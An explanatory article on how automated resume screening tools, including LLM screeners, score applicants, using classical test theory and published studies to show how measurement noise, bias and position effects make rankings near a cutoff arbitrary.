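# Arbitrary rankings in automated resume screening: measurement noise, institutional pedigree and how experience is described

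## How software ranks job applicants from their resumes

Automated resume screening uses software to score, filter or rank job applicants from the text of their resumes. It takes place between the application form and the first interview. Employers use it largely because of the volume of applications. Goldman Sachs, for example, received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internships, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025).

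The software gives each resume a score, a number or grade that estimates candidate fit, meaning how well the person would do a particular job. Nobody can observe fit from a document, so every score contains some measurement error, which is the difference between the score and the candidate's fit on the same scale. When many applicants have nearly the same score, a small error is enough to decide who gets an interview. A common objection to these systems is therefore that the order of candidates may be arbitrary near the cutoff, the score or rank below which an employer considers nobody further. Arbitrary here means that chance or something irrelevant to the job could have reversed the order.

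The objection is easiest to examine with two people who ought to tie. Dana and Robin, both invented, apply to an insurance company for a data engineering job, which mostly involves writing programs that move and clean records. They would do it equally well. Dana has a computer science degree from a well-known university and five years as a data engineer at two large firms. Robin has no degree. While supervising shifts in a warehouse, Robin learned programming from free online courses and rebuilt the warehouse's stock database. After a gap of eight months, Robin did similar work for freight companies for five years, the first three as a freelancer.

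### From a file to a score

Each applicant uploads a file, usually a PDF or a word-processor document, and a program extracts the text. A PDF records each character's position on the page but often not the reading order, so the extracted text of a two-column resume can mix lines from both columns. A scanned page is an image and needs character recognition first.

A parser then splits the text into fields: name, schools, degrees, employers, job titles, dates and skills. It uses cues such as headings, date formats and lists of known job titles. Dana's resume follows the usual pattern and is easy to parse. Robin put the freelance work under the heading "Projects", so a parser that looks for jobs under "Employment" may record two years of experience instead of five. Every later step that depends on this field would then use the wrong number.

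The software then compares the resume with the job description. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 Harvard Business School and Accenture report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, describes recruiting systems in which employers typically filter applicants before ranking them. Employers set hard requirements, such as a bachelor's degree or a professional license, and the system removes anyone who lacks them. It then ranks the remaining applicants by other attributes, such as length of experience or key words on the resume. The job description may be out of date. For middle-skills jobs (roughly, those held by people without a bachelor's degree), 72% of the employers in the report reused an existing posting or modified it only slightly.

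The comparison yields a score, and the employer either applies a cutoff to it or works down a sorted list.

### Four ways of scoring

Methods for scoring resumes have accumulated over two decades. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) describe the progression from rules and text search to ranking models, neural networks and then large language models. They note that working products still combine the old filters with the new components, so a single "match score" may come from several methods.

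The oldest method counts words. In its simplest form, the employer lists ten terms and the score is the number that appear on the resume, so Dana might get eight and Robin five. A refinement called term-frequency weighting gives more credit to a term that appears often in one resume and rarely in the others. One common formula multiplies the number of appearances by the logarithm of (all resumes ÷ resumes containing the term). Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants mention Python, a programming language, and only 50 mention Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs. Each mention of Python then adds ln(1,000/800), or about 0.22, and each mention of Airflow adds ln(1,000/50), or about 3.0, so one mention of Airflow adds more than a dozen mentions of Python. If Robin did the same scheduling with a different program, that work adds nothing to Robin's score.

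Text embeddings avoid the dependence on exact words. An embedding model converts a passage into a list of numbers, called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the resume's vector and the job description's, which equals 1 when the two directions coincide. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the job description's vector is (0.6, 0.8), Dana's resume is (0.8, 0.6) and Robin's is (0.96, 0.28). All three have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products, which is 0.96 for Dana and 0.80 for Robin. Robin's phrase "nightly programs that copied stock records to accounting" can count toward a requirement for "data pipelines", although the two share no important word. But the cosine measures closeness of subject matter, so a resume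 from someone who attended a seminar on data pipelines may also score well.

Other systems learn what to reward from past hiring. The developer uses people the employer hired as positive examples and other people as negative ones, then fits a statistical model that estimates how likely a new applicant is to belong to the positive group. If 45 of the insurer's 50 data engineers have computer science degrees, and such degrees are rarer among the negative examples, the model will probably give the degree a positive weight. Dana might score 0.81 and Robin 0.44.

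A well-documented case of this approach uses online games instead of resumes, but the statistical step is the same. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained four years of records from the vendor pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. For each client, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The resulting model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". Such a model estimates how closely an applicant resembles current employees, which indicates fit only if the employer chose those employees well and turned away nobody just as good. Models that learn from recruiters' behavior have a related weakness because, as Zhao and Wei note, behavioral data mix up what the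 recruiter saw, what the recruiter liked and who was qualified.

The newest method is the LLM screener, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) prompted to score, compare or rank resumes. The prompt contains the job description and the resume text, and might include an instruction to give a grade out of 100 with a sentence of explanation. The model could return 84 for Dana and 78 for Robin, and mention Robin's lack of formal training. Another option is to give the model two resumes and have it pick the better one. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this second approach, and the model can also abstain if the prompt allows it. A sorting procedure can then build a full ranking from many such comparisons. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models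 for this without adapting them, though they concede that reliable statistics are hard to get.

### Rejecting applicants and ordering them

Depending on the employer's settings, some tools automatically reject applicants with low scores. Almost half the companies that Fuller and colleagues surveyed screened out resumes solely because of an employment gap of more than six months. Such a filter would reject Robin for the eight-month gap before any of the four scoring methods was applied, and no recruiter would learn of the gap.

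Other tools only order or label the applicants and leave the decision to a recruiter. Some pymetrics clients saw the plain recommendation, while others saw red, yellow and green labels or five tiers. These tools reject no one outright, but an applicant's chances depend on how far down the list the recruiter reads. Positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to review by hand, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. This is a sensible assumption, but they did not observe the employers' final decisions. When there are fewer applications, recruiters follow the ranking less closely. In research the paper cites, they shortlisted candidates from the bottom half of a ranking between 18 and 31 percent of the time.

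A tool's legal or technical label therefore matters less than one might expect, because a recruiter who has time for only 50 resumes will stop after the fiftieth even if nobody configured a cutoff.

### How many employers use such tools

*Hidden Workers* is the source of the most widely circulated figure on resume screening, that about 90 percent of employers screen applicants with software or AI, but it measured this share only among companies that already used a recruitment management system. Early in 2020, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 senior leaders at companies with at least 50 employees in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Only 63% of the companies used such a system (75% in the United States). The survey reports that 94% used their system to "filter or rank" candidates at the initial stage for middle-skills jobs, and 92% for high-skills jobs. These must be percentages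 of the 63%, since companies without a system cannot use one to filter, so the share of all surveyed companies was just under 60 percent. Checking only whether an applicant had a degree counted as filtering. The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so it does not cover LLM screeners.

Later accounts left out these limits. Bommasani and colleagues cite the report when they state that over 90% of US employers rely on hiring algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary of their research for a general audience, states that ninety percent of US employers use "AI screening tools". The World Economic Forum article, which promotes an AI interviewer from the company micro1, states that more than 90% of employers use "some form of automated system" and gives no source. Castleman and colleagues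 cite that article but rightly write that employers "allegedly" use the tools at this rate.

Newer surveys that ask about AI directly report lower numbers, at least among human resources staff. SHRM, an American association for the profession, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents' organizations, 39% used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Recruiting here includes tasks such as writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews, so the share using AI on resumes must be 27% or less, although SHRM (2026) lists resume screening among the common uses. HR.com's *Future of Recruitment Technologies 2025-26* (2025) reports higher use in hiring, with 49% of organizations using AI to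 some extent, 14% extensively and 37% not at all.

*8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 hiring managers for the company Resume Genius, in which 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring. According to Bramwell, the tools mainly supported administrative and early-stage tasks and did not replace human decision-making. *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), published two months later by WICPA, a Wisconsin accountants' association, reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them.

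The 65% is hard to reconcile with that description, or with the 27% of organizations in SHRM's survey that used AI in recruiting, so it is not a reliable rate of automatic rejection across employers. A safer reading is that software filtering or ranking in some form was already common among mid-sized and large employers in 2020, and that only a minority of all organizations used AI in recruiting at the end of 2025. Applicants will encounter AI in recruiting more often than the 27% suggests, because large employers are more likely to use it and receive more applications.

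### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

Suppose that Robin's fit for a job is 75 on a scale of 100 and the employer's cutoff is 70. One version of Robin's resume scores 73, and another with the same facts in a different order scores 67. This difference is due to noise, which is measurement error that varies unpredictably between candidates, versions of a resume or runs of the software. If the tool also scores self-taught applicants six points lower, on average, than graduates who would do the job equally well, it has a bias, which is measurement error that pushes the scores of an identifiable group in one direction on average. Noise tends to cancel out when many scores are averaged, but bias does not. Robin gets only one score from this employer, so Robin can't tell whether noise or bias caused a rejection.

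Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variation is noise. Getting the same score twice from the same resume is weak evidence of reliability. A keyword counter always gives an unchanged resume the same score, but that score can change when a candidate replaces "database" with "SQL".

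Validity is the degree to which scores track candidate fit. A tool that ranked applicants by the length of their surnames would have almost perfect reliability but no validity. A tool cannot have high validity and low reliability, because scores that are mostly noise cannot track anything closely. Bias is harder than noise to catch with a reliability check, because a penalty that falls on Robin every time looks the same as a lasting difference between Robin and Dana.

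Castleman and colleagues express validity as two requirements for any screener, human or automated. Qualifications relevant to the job must affect the choice, and irrelevant characteristics must not. If one candidate has all of another's relevant qualifications and some additional ones, the screener should prefer that candidate. If their relevant qualifications are identical, it should treat them as equal. Many systems cannot record a tie, so if Dana and Robin both score 75, such a system still ranks one of them first, based on something other than fit.

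## Measurement error and what it does to a ranking

A tie like the one between Dana and Robin is an extreme case. Most applicants differ at least a little in fit, and whether a score puts them in the right order depends on how large those differences are compared with the measurement error. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for test scores, makes this precise. It starts from one line:

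score = fit + error

### The model and its assumptions

Suppose that fit among the applicants for the insurer's job averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures spread. When values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose also that the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 5. If error has nothing to do with fit, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the scores have a variance of 100 + 25 = 125 and a standard deviation of about 11.2. Reliability, written r, is the share that comes from fit:

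r = variance of fit ÷ variance of scores = 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8

No employer can compute this directly, because nobody observes fit. But if the same resumes are scored a second time, with fresh errors of the same size, fit is the only thing the two sets of scores have in common, and the correlation between them equals r, as Lewis (2018) shows in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*. The correlation between the scores and fit is √r, or about 0.89 here. This square root is also the upper limit on validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40, which cannot correlate above 0.63 with any outcome, however strong the underlying relationship.

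The calculations below assume that fit and error are normally distributed, that errors average zero at every level of fit and have the same spread for everyone, and that one applicant's error is unrelated to another's. Lewis writes that the normal distributions and the equal spread "certainly do not hold, except for simulated data", but argues that the model's formulas are useful anyway.

Results about the order of a pair do not depend much on the assumption of a normal distribution. They involve only ranks, so stretching the scale does not change them. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) notes that the underlying measure also extends to elliptical distributions, a wider family that includes some with far more extreme values. Results about the top 5 percent are more fragile because they depend on the shape of the distribution's tail.

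If error depends on fit, the variances of fit and error no longer add up to the variance of the scores. For example, a tool that cannot give more than 100 points will underrate the very best applicants, and r can then no longer be read as a share of the variance. If errors do not average zero for some group, the tool is biased, and the formulas for noise understate how often it misjudges members of that group. The spread of errors may also differ between groups, a case that Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) analyze in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*.

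Reliability also depends on how much the applicants differ in fit. If the insurer first filters out applicants who lack certain qualifications, and the standard deviation of fit among the rest falls from 10 to 5, the same tool with the same errors has a reliability of 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrated this with a language model that checked short science answers against checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. In simulations that held this error rate fixed and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, a standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A vendor's claim of 0.8 reliability therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the applicants on whom it was measured.

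### How often a ranking gets a pair right

Whether the better of two randomly chosen applicants gets the higher score depends on the difference in their fit and the difference in their measurement errors. Each pair can be plotted as a point, with the difference in fit on the horizontal axis and the difference in error on the vertical axis, each divided by its own standard deviation. Both differences are normally distributed and independent, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.

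The order comes out wrong when the errors favor the weaker applicant by more points than the gap in fit. Those cases fill two opposite wedges of the sheet. At r = 0.5, error varies exactly as much as fit does, and each wedge has an angle of 45 degrees. Together they take up 90 of the 360 degrees, so the ranking gets a quarter of pairs wrong. In general,

chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π

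This is a special case of a result about any two normally distributed quantities. If their correlation is ρ, the chance that two randomly chosen cases are in the same order on both is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) traces this result to a 1994 paper by Dunlap and uses height as an example. The correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is about 0.40, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time.

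The same result gives the chance that two independent scorings put a pair of resumes in the same order. The correlation between the two scorings is r instead of √r, so the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Reliability | Standard deviation of error, if that of fit is 10 | Right order for a random pair | Two independent scorings agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 85% | 80% |
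| 0.9 | 3.3 | 90% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 93% | 90% |

At a reliability of 0.8, an employer who replaced one tool with another equally reliable one would see about a fifth of all pairs of candidates change order if the two tools' errors were unrelated, which is a strong assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' and humans' ratings of how well resumes fit jobs, and puts the typical correlation between two models' errors at roughly 0.65. Some of this correlation must come from the human ratings, since a human mistake counts as an error by both models. But if the figure were right, two tools with a reliability of 0.8 would agree on about 88% of pairs while each ordered only 85% correctly, so their agreement would be poor evidence that either was correct.

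Random pairs include many easy ones. In the insurer's pool, two random applicants differ in fit by about 11 points on average, and a recruiter near the cutoff faces much closer calls. Suppose two candidates are d points apart in fit and each score has an error with standard deviation s. The difference between their errors has a standard deviation of s√2, so

chance of the wrong order = Φ(−d/(s√2))

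where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For d = 3 and s = 5 this is Φ(−0.42), or about 34 percent. At 10 points apart it falls to 8 percent. The formula is not special to testing. In *CL*, a teaching note by Wuensch (2015), the same arithmetic shows that a randomly chosen American man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time.

To use the formula, an employer needs to know s. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI resume scoring, computes s as the standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability). For the insurer, this gives 11.2 × √0.2, or about 5 points. The result includes only the kinds of error that the reliability estimate measures. If the estimate comes from rerunning identical resumes, s leaves out error caused by differences in wording.

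In one experiment, language models that compared chatbot answers showed the same pattern, with stable verdicts on many pairs and nearly random verdicts on some. For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose 29 pairs of answers of similar quality and had each of two OpenAI models judge every pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority verdict for that pair. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs. In many of these unstable pairs, the two answers had almost equal average scores when the models graded them separately. Yagubyan also varied which answer came first, so some of the reversals reflect a preference for a position and would not occur in a fixed order.

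### What happens at the cutoff

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the insurer and the top 5 percent by score advance. If scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 11.2, the cutoff is about 68.4. An applicant with a fit of 70, two standard deviations above average, advances unless the error is below −1.6 points, so their chance of advancing is about 63 percent. An applicant with a fit of 65 needs an error of at least +3.4 points and has about a 25 percent chance. The chance is about 5 percent at a fit of 60 and 91 percent at 75.

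If Dana and Robin both have a fit of 70, and the tool has no bias against either, they have the same chance of advancing. The chance that exactly one of them advances is still 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 47 percent.

Errors matter most near the cutoff because an error changes the outcome only if it is larger than the applicant's distance from the cutoff. With errors of about 5 points, an applicant with a fit of 40 will almost certainly be rejected and one with a fit of 85 will almost certainly advance. Applicants near the cutoff also differ very little in fit. The 50th-best and 60th-best of the 1,000 applicants by fit would typically be less than a point apart, so there is about a 45 percent chance that their scores put them in the wrong order.

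Over the whole pool, about 31 of the 50 people who advance would be among the 50 best by fit, and the other 19 would displace better candidates. (Liu and colleagues give the general formula for this kind of overlap between two cutoffs.) One could call this 96 percent accuracy, since only 38 of 1,000 applicants get the wrong outcome, or a shortlist that is more than a third wrong.

Real screening models show the same contrast. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models score 572 unchanged resumes in 11 occupations seven times each. Run-to-run reliability was 0.942 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.987 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When resumes were labeled "fit" or "not fit" using a cutoff of 50 points out of 100, only 5.6% of Luna's labels and 1.7% of Sol's differed from the resume's most common label. But of the five resumes with the highest average scores in each occupation,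 a single run left out an average of 30% with Luna and 18% with Sol. Ties caused part of this, because the models used coarse scales and several resumes often had the same score at the edge of the top five. The researchers also recomputed the labels at every cutoff from 5 to 95 and found the most changes where scores were most crowded.

The employer loses much less than the applicants do. In the insurer's case, the 50 people who advance have an average fit of about 68.5, compared with 70.6 if the scores had no error. Most of the 19 people wrongly left out are only slightly better than the 19 who replaced them, so an employer could use such a tool for years without noticing a problem.

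### Moving a score toward the average

A high score is probably too high. In the insurer's pool, an applicant who scores 75 is more likely to be someone with a lower fit and a lucky error than someone with a higher fit and an unlucky one, because there are more people with lower fit. The remedy is shrinkage, which moves the score toward the average of a reference group. Lewis credits the formula to the statistician T. L. Kelley:

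best estimate of fit = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

With r = 0.8 and an average of 50, a score of 75 gives an estimate of 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70. With r = 0.5 the estimate is 62.5, and with r = 0 it is 50 for everyone, since the scores carry no information. At r = 0.8, the true fit of people who score 75 still varies around 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

Shrinking everyone's score toward the same average does not make a ranking any less arbitrary, because the order of candidates stays the same, as Brennan (2012) points out in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*. The order can change if different groups' scores shrink toward different averages. Suppose Dana, who has a computer science degree, and Robin, who is self-taught, both score 72. Applicants with computer science degrees average 55, and self-taught applicants average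 45. At r = 0.8, Dana's estimate is 68.6 and Robin's is 66.6. If the group averages are correct and the errors are unbiased, this method predicts more accurately, but it ranks Robin below Dana because of how other self-taught applicants scored.

Brennan also points out that a person has as many estimates as groups they belong to. Robin is also a former freelancer and a former warehouse supervisor, and the formula does not determine which group's average to use. The estimates are also biased for individuals. An applicant whose true fit is 75 will receive an estimate of 70 on average, because the formula minimizes error across the whole group, which makes it less accurate for unusual members. The errors in these estimates depend on fit, which violates an assumption of the model, and calculating reliability from the shrunken scores as a ratio of variances gives 1/r. Here that is 1.25, which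 is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1.

### Hard cases

The model treats error as noise, but a ranking is arbitrary if either chance or something irrelevant to the job could have reversed it. Cases where only one of the two could have done so would test this definition.

A scorer can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. If a tool deducts six points from Robin every time, two scorings of the same resumes will have a correlation of 1, which will look like perfect reliability. The calculation cannot separate the deduction from fit, because both are the same in every run. Ul Haq and colleagues found something close to this in Laya, an open model that selects among fixed answers without writing text. Laya gave identical scores in all seven runs, but on a separate set of labeled resumes, the chance that it scored a suitable resume above an unsuitable one was about 52%, close to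 the 50% expected from random scoring. Adding one line to the top of a resume, such as a name, pushed between 12% and 24% of shortlisted candidates out of the top five.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, reports a milder version of this problem. The models were consistent, but each erred in its own direction, and the best one agreed with trained human raters as closely as the raters agreed with each other on only one of four sets of essays. Rankings by Laya, the worst tool in the test, are clearly arbitrary even though no run involves chance, because the order depends on things that have little to do with the job. A definition of "arbitrary" that covered only random decisions would exclude them.

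A noisy scorer can be right on average and still rank two applicants arbitrarily. If it scored Dana and Robin a thousand times each, their averages would be almost the same, and neither has a worse chance than the other before the scoring starts. This arguably treats them equally, as a lottery would. But each gets only one score (an employer could average several, at some cost), and the applicant with the lower score may be told that the other was a better match. The order is arbitrary because a second run might have reversed it. Whether it is also unfair is a separate question, and the applicants' equal chances are a reason to think it is not.

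The hardest case is when employers disagree about what fit means. Ul Haq and colleagues used a scoring scheme in which required skills counted for 30 points out of 100 and education for 5. Suppose Robin scores 0.2 higher than Dana on skills and 0.6 lower on education, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they are equal on everything else. Under this scheme, Robin leads by 6 − 3 = 3 points. If another insurer gives skills 20 points and education 15, Dana leads by 9 − 4 = 5. Neither ranking contains an error, because the two employers are measuring different things.

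The validity requirements of Castleman and colleagues also don't determine whether Dana or Robin should rank higher, because Dana has a degree that Robin lacks and Robin is ahead on skills. An employer may have good reasons for its weights, so not every such order is arbitrary. For example, an insurer has a reason to give education 15 points if it has seen its best engineers come from computer science courses. But if it has never looked at the vendor's default weights, the order of its applicants depends on a setting that somebody else happened to choose. The error model applies only after an employer has decided what it wants to measure.

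### The argument for arbitrary rankings

The argument in its present form comes largely from *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at IBM, Lancaster University and the hiring-software company Workable. They write that relying on single scores "can lead to arbitrary rankings in hiring scenarios", and name non-traditional backgrounds, institutional pedigree and how candidates describe their expertise as sources of noise.

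The evidence from Nair and colleagues is suggestive at best. In a simulation with a known true order, they added normally distributed noise to the scores, and the ranking moved further from the truth as the noise grew, as it must under the model. They also took pools of 1,000 candidates for real jobs, hid random features of each candidate's record, rescored the candidates many times and ranked them by average position. For two data engineering jobs, the overlap between the candidates chosen this way and those chosen by the original scores was only 0.18 and 0.04, where 1 means identical lists. But hiding a feature may remove a real qualification, and a valid score should then fall. The low overlap therefore shows that the scores are sensitive to what is in the record, not that they are noisy. Nair and colleagues do not measure how much noise comes from any of the sources they name.

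A fuller version of the argument separates the claims that need evidence from those that follow by arithmetic:

1. Screening scores contain errors that are large compared with the differences in fit between applicants near the cutoff. This fails if scores turn out to be much more precise than in the insurer's example.
2. A substantial part of the error comes from things that have no bearing on the job. Candidates for this are variation between runs, the presentation of a resume, pedigree beyond what it indicates about ability, and careers that the tool misreads. If pedigree predicts performance well, for instance, rewarding it is partly a way of measuring fit.
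3. Many applicants are close to the cutoff. This is likely when large pools compete for few places, and unlikely when a job attracts a handful of applicants of very different quality.
4. Therefore chance or irrelevant factors could have reversed many of the decisions near the cutoff, and that part of the ranking is arbitrary. This step follows from the first three by the calculations above.
5. Employers have an alternative that is less arbitrary and not much worse in other respects. If human recruiters are noisier than the software, going back to them would not help.
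6. An applicant who loses the chance of a job to an arbitrary order has a legitimate complaint. Someone who thinks that employers owe applicants nothing beyond obeying the law will reject this, whatever the size of the errors.
7. Therefore employers should not reject people on the basis of small differences in score.

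## The same resume scored more than once

The first premise of that argument is that scores contain large errors. Anyone with access to a screening tool can check this by submitting the same resume several times. The candidate's fit stays the same, so any difference between the scores must be error. The check can't detect a penalty that is the same every time, or the effect of wording. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) studies the effect of wording by rewriting resumes. Nearly all the evidence from repeated scoring concerns LLM screeners, because a keyword counter always gives the same resume the same score.

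### Where the differences come from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word, a number or part of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At a temperature of 1, the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives "84" a probability of 50%, "82" 30% and "78" 20%, the same resume will score 78 in one run out of five.

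Lower temperatures favor the most likely token. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the 84 in this example comes up more than 99% of the time. But if "84" starts at 41% and "78" at 40%, with the rest spread thinly over other grades, 78 still comes up in 44% of runs. So a low temperature removes the variation when one grade is much more likely than the others, but leaves most of it when two grades are nearly tied.

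At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so identical inputs should produce identical outputs, but often they don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that rounding alone doesn't explain the different outputs, because a computer that repeats a calculation in exactly the same way also rounds it in the same way. But a server handles requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order of the additions, which shifts the probabilities very slightly.

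The shift usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may then be different, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. This matters for tools that have the model write comments before it gives a grade. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, Thinking Machines Lab sent a model 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After its engineers removed the effect of batch size, the answers were all the same.

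Robin's score could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server when it scored the resume. This can be fixed, but the fix slows the server by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). An employer that buys screening from a vendor does not run the server, so it cannot choose to apply the fix.

### Ten identical applications

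The best-known test of commercial products is *Humanless Resources?* (2026), by the British charity Privacy International. In January and February 2026, researchers opened free trial accounts with two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. They posted ten identical listings for a technologist and ten for a legal officer. For each job, they created ten applicants with the same resume, and each applicant applied to one listing.

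On Talenteria, the legal officer's resume scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal's scores varied less, at least for the human-written resumes. It gave eight of the ten technologists a 28% match and gave the other two different figures. Talenteria's scores also varied when all ten applicants applied to a single listing, so the duplicate listings do not explain the variation.

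The researchers then ran a second round with a cutoff of 6 on Talenteria. Two of the ten legal officers scored below it, although neither the candidate nor the job differed in any way. That suggests about a one in five chance of rejection by luck alone, but ten attempts are too few to pin the figure down, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The technologists' scores varied almost as much in the first round, and it made no difference to them because they were all far below 6. (The trial software did not apply its own cutoff correctly. It rejected only two of the ten technologists and left both low-scoring legal officers unsorted, along with one who had scored 7.)

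Privacy International also had ChatGPT write a resume for each job from the job description, and submitted them unedited. These resumes named no employers or universities, and the technologist's still had a placeholder for the degree. Both platforms nevertheless scored them higher than the human-written ones. For the technologist job on Talenteria, the lowest score for the ChatGPT resume was 4.4 and the highest for the human-written one was 3.3, so noise cannot explain the gap. Privacy International suspects keyword matching, which is plausible because the ChatGPT resumes reused wording from the job descriptions. However, the comparison does not control for qualifications, because a ChatGPT resume may claim skills that the human-written one does not. The ChatGPT resumes' scores were also noisy. On Manatal, the technologist version received a 55% match in one application and 78% in another.

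Talenteria replied that it had since moved from a GPT-4 generation model to GPT-5 and updated its scoring logic, so some of the results "may not reflect the current product". It added that employers should not reject candidates based on its scores alone. Manatal did not respond. The test shows that products on sale in early 2026 gave one candidate scores both above and below a realistic cutoff. But it covered two resumes in trial accounts, so it cannot show how common such variation is among paying customers, or how large it is now.

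### A hundred runs on one resume

HackerRank, a company that sells coding tests to employers, has published the code of a resume-scoring tool. Kinsky (2026), in *HackerRank open sourced its ATS* (applicant tracking system), ran the tool 100 times on Kinsky's own resume. The scores ranged from 66 to 99. With a cutoff of 85, the same resume would have failed 65% of the time.

The tool first calls a language model six times to extract facts from the resume, then adds information from the applicant's public GitHub code and asks the model for grades in several categories. The grades varied much more in some categories than in others. Technical skills received 8 points out of 10 in 98 of the 100 runs, while the grade for personal projects varied widely, even though the instructions for grading projects were more detailed than those for work experience. Kinsky attributes this to the fact that judging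 the quality of a project is more subjective than going through a checklist of skills.

The 33-point range is a poor guide to LLM screeners in general. The tool's default model, Gemma 3 4B, runs on a personal computer and is tiny by current standards, with about four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Scoring one resume also can't measure reliability, which compares noise with the differences between candidates. When Kinsky switched to a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 50 runs gave scores from 48 to 64, about half the earlier range, but a cutoff of 60 would still have failed the resume 28% of the time. The two OpenAI models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested were much steadier.

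In Kinsky's most worrying result, the Gemini model gave the resume 25 points out of 25 for work experience in every run. It also gave 25 to an old version of the resume that listed a single internship.

Webster found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, which tested 13 versions of free chatbots in mid-2025. Each version scored resumes for three jobs in three separate rounds. Ten of the 13 had a reliability coefficient of at least 0.75, which is usually considered good or excellent. But the study deliberately used resumes that were far apart in quality, which inflates the coefficient. The slower version of Gemini had a reliability above 0.90 even though the standard deviation of its scores for the weakest resume was 29.5% of their average, the largest in the study. The fast version of Grok gave nearly every resume the same high score, so its reliability was only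 0.083 even though its scores hardly changed between rounds. For a job as a human resources manager, it gave 92 to the resume written for that job, 92 to a call center manager's and 89 to a finance manager's.

### The order in which resumes are shown

When a tool asks a model to compare resumes, the model has to put one of them first. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) measured how much this matters. For each of 14 jobs in India, they generated a resume that met every required qualification and no others. They then made 14 variants of each by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 resumes in total. Human experts who compared some of the pairs agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time.

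Roy and colleagues used four open-weight models, which anyone can download, to judge the resumes at temperature 0, with 20 calls per resume. They asked for decisions in six forms: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two resumes, and a ranking of four.

When choosing between two resumes, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. The difference was 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and both of these models picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker resume was more likely to win in that order, but this holds only if ties were rare, because the models could also declare a tie. The researchers also showed the models groups of four resumes in all 24 possible orders. The strongest resume was most likely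 to win when it came last, and its chances fell the earlier it came.

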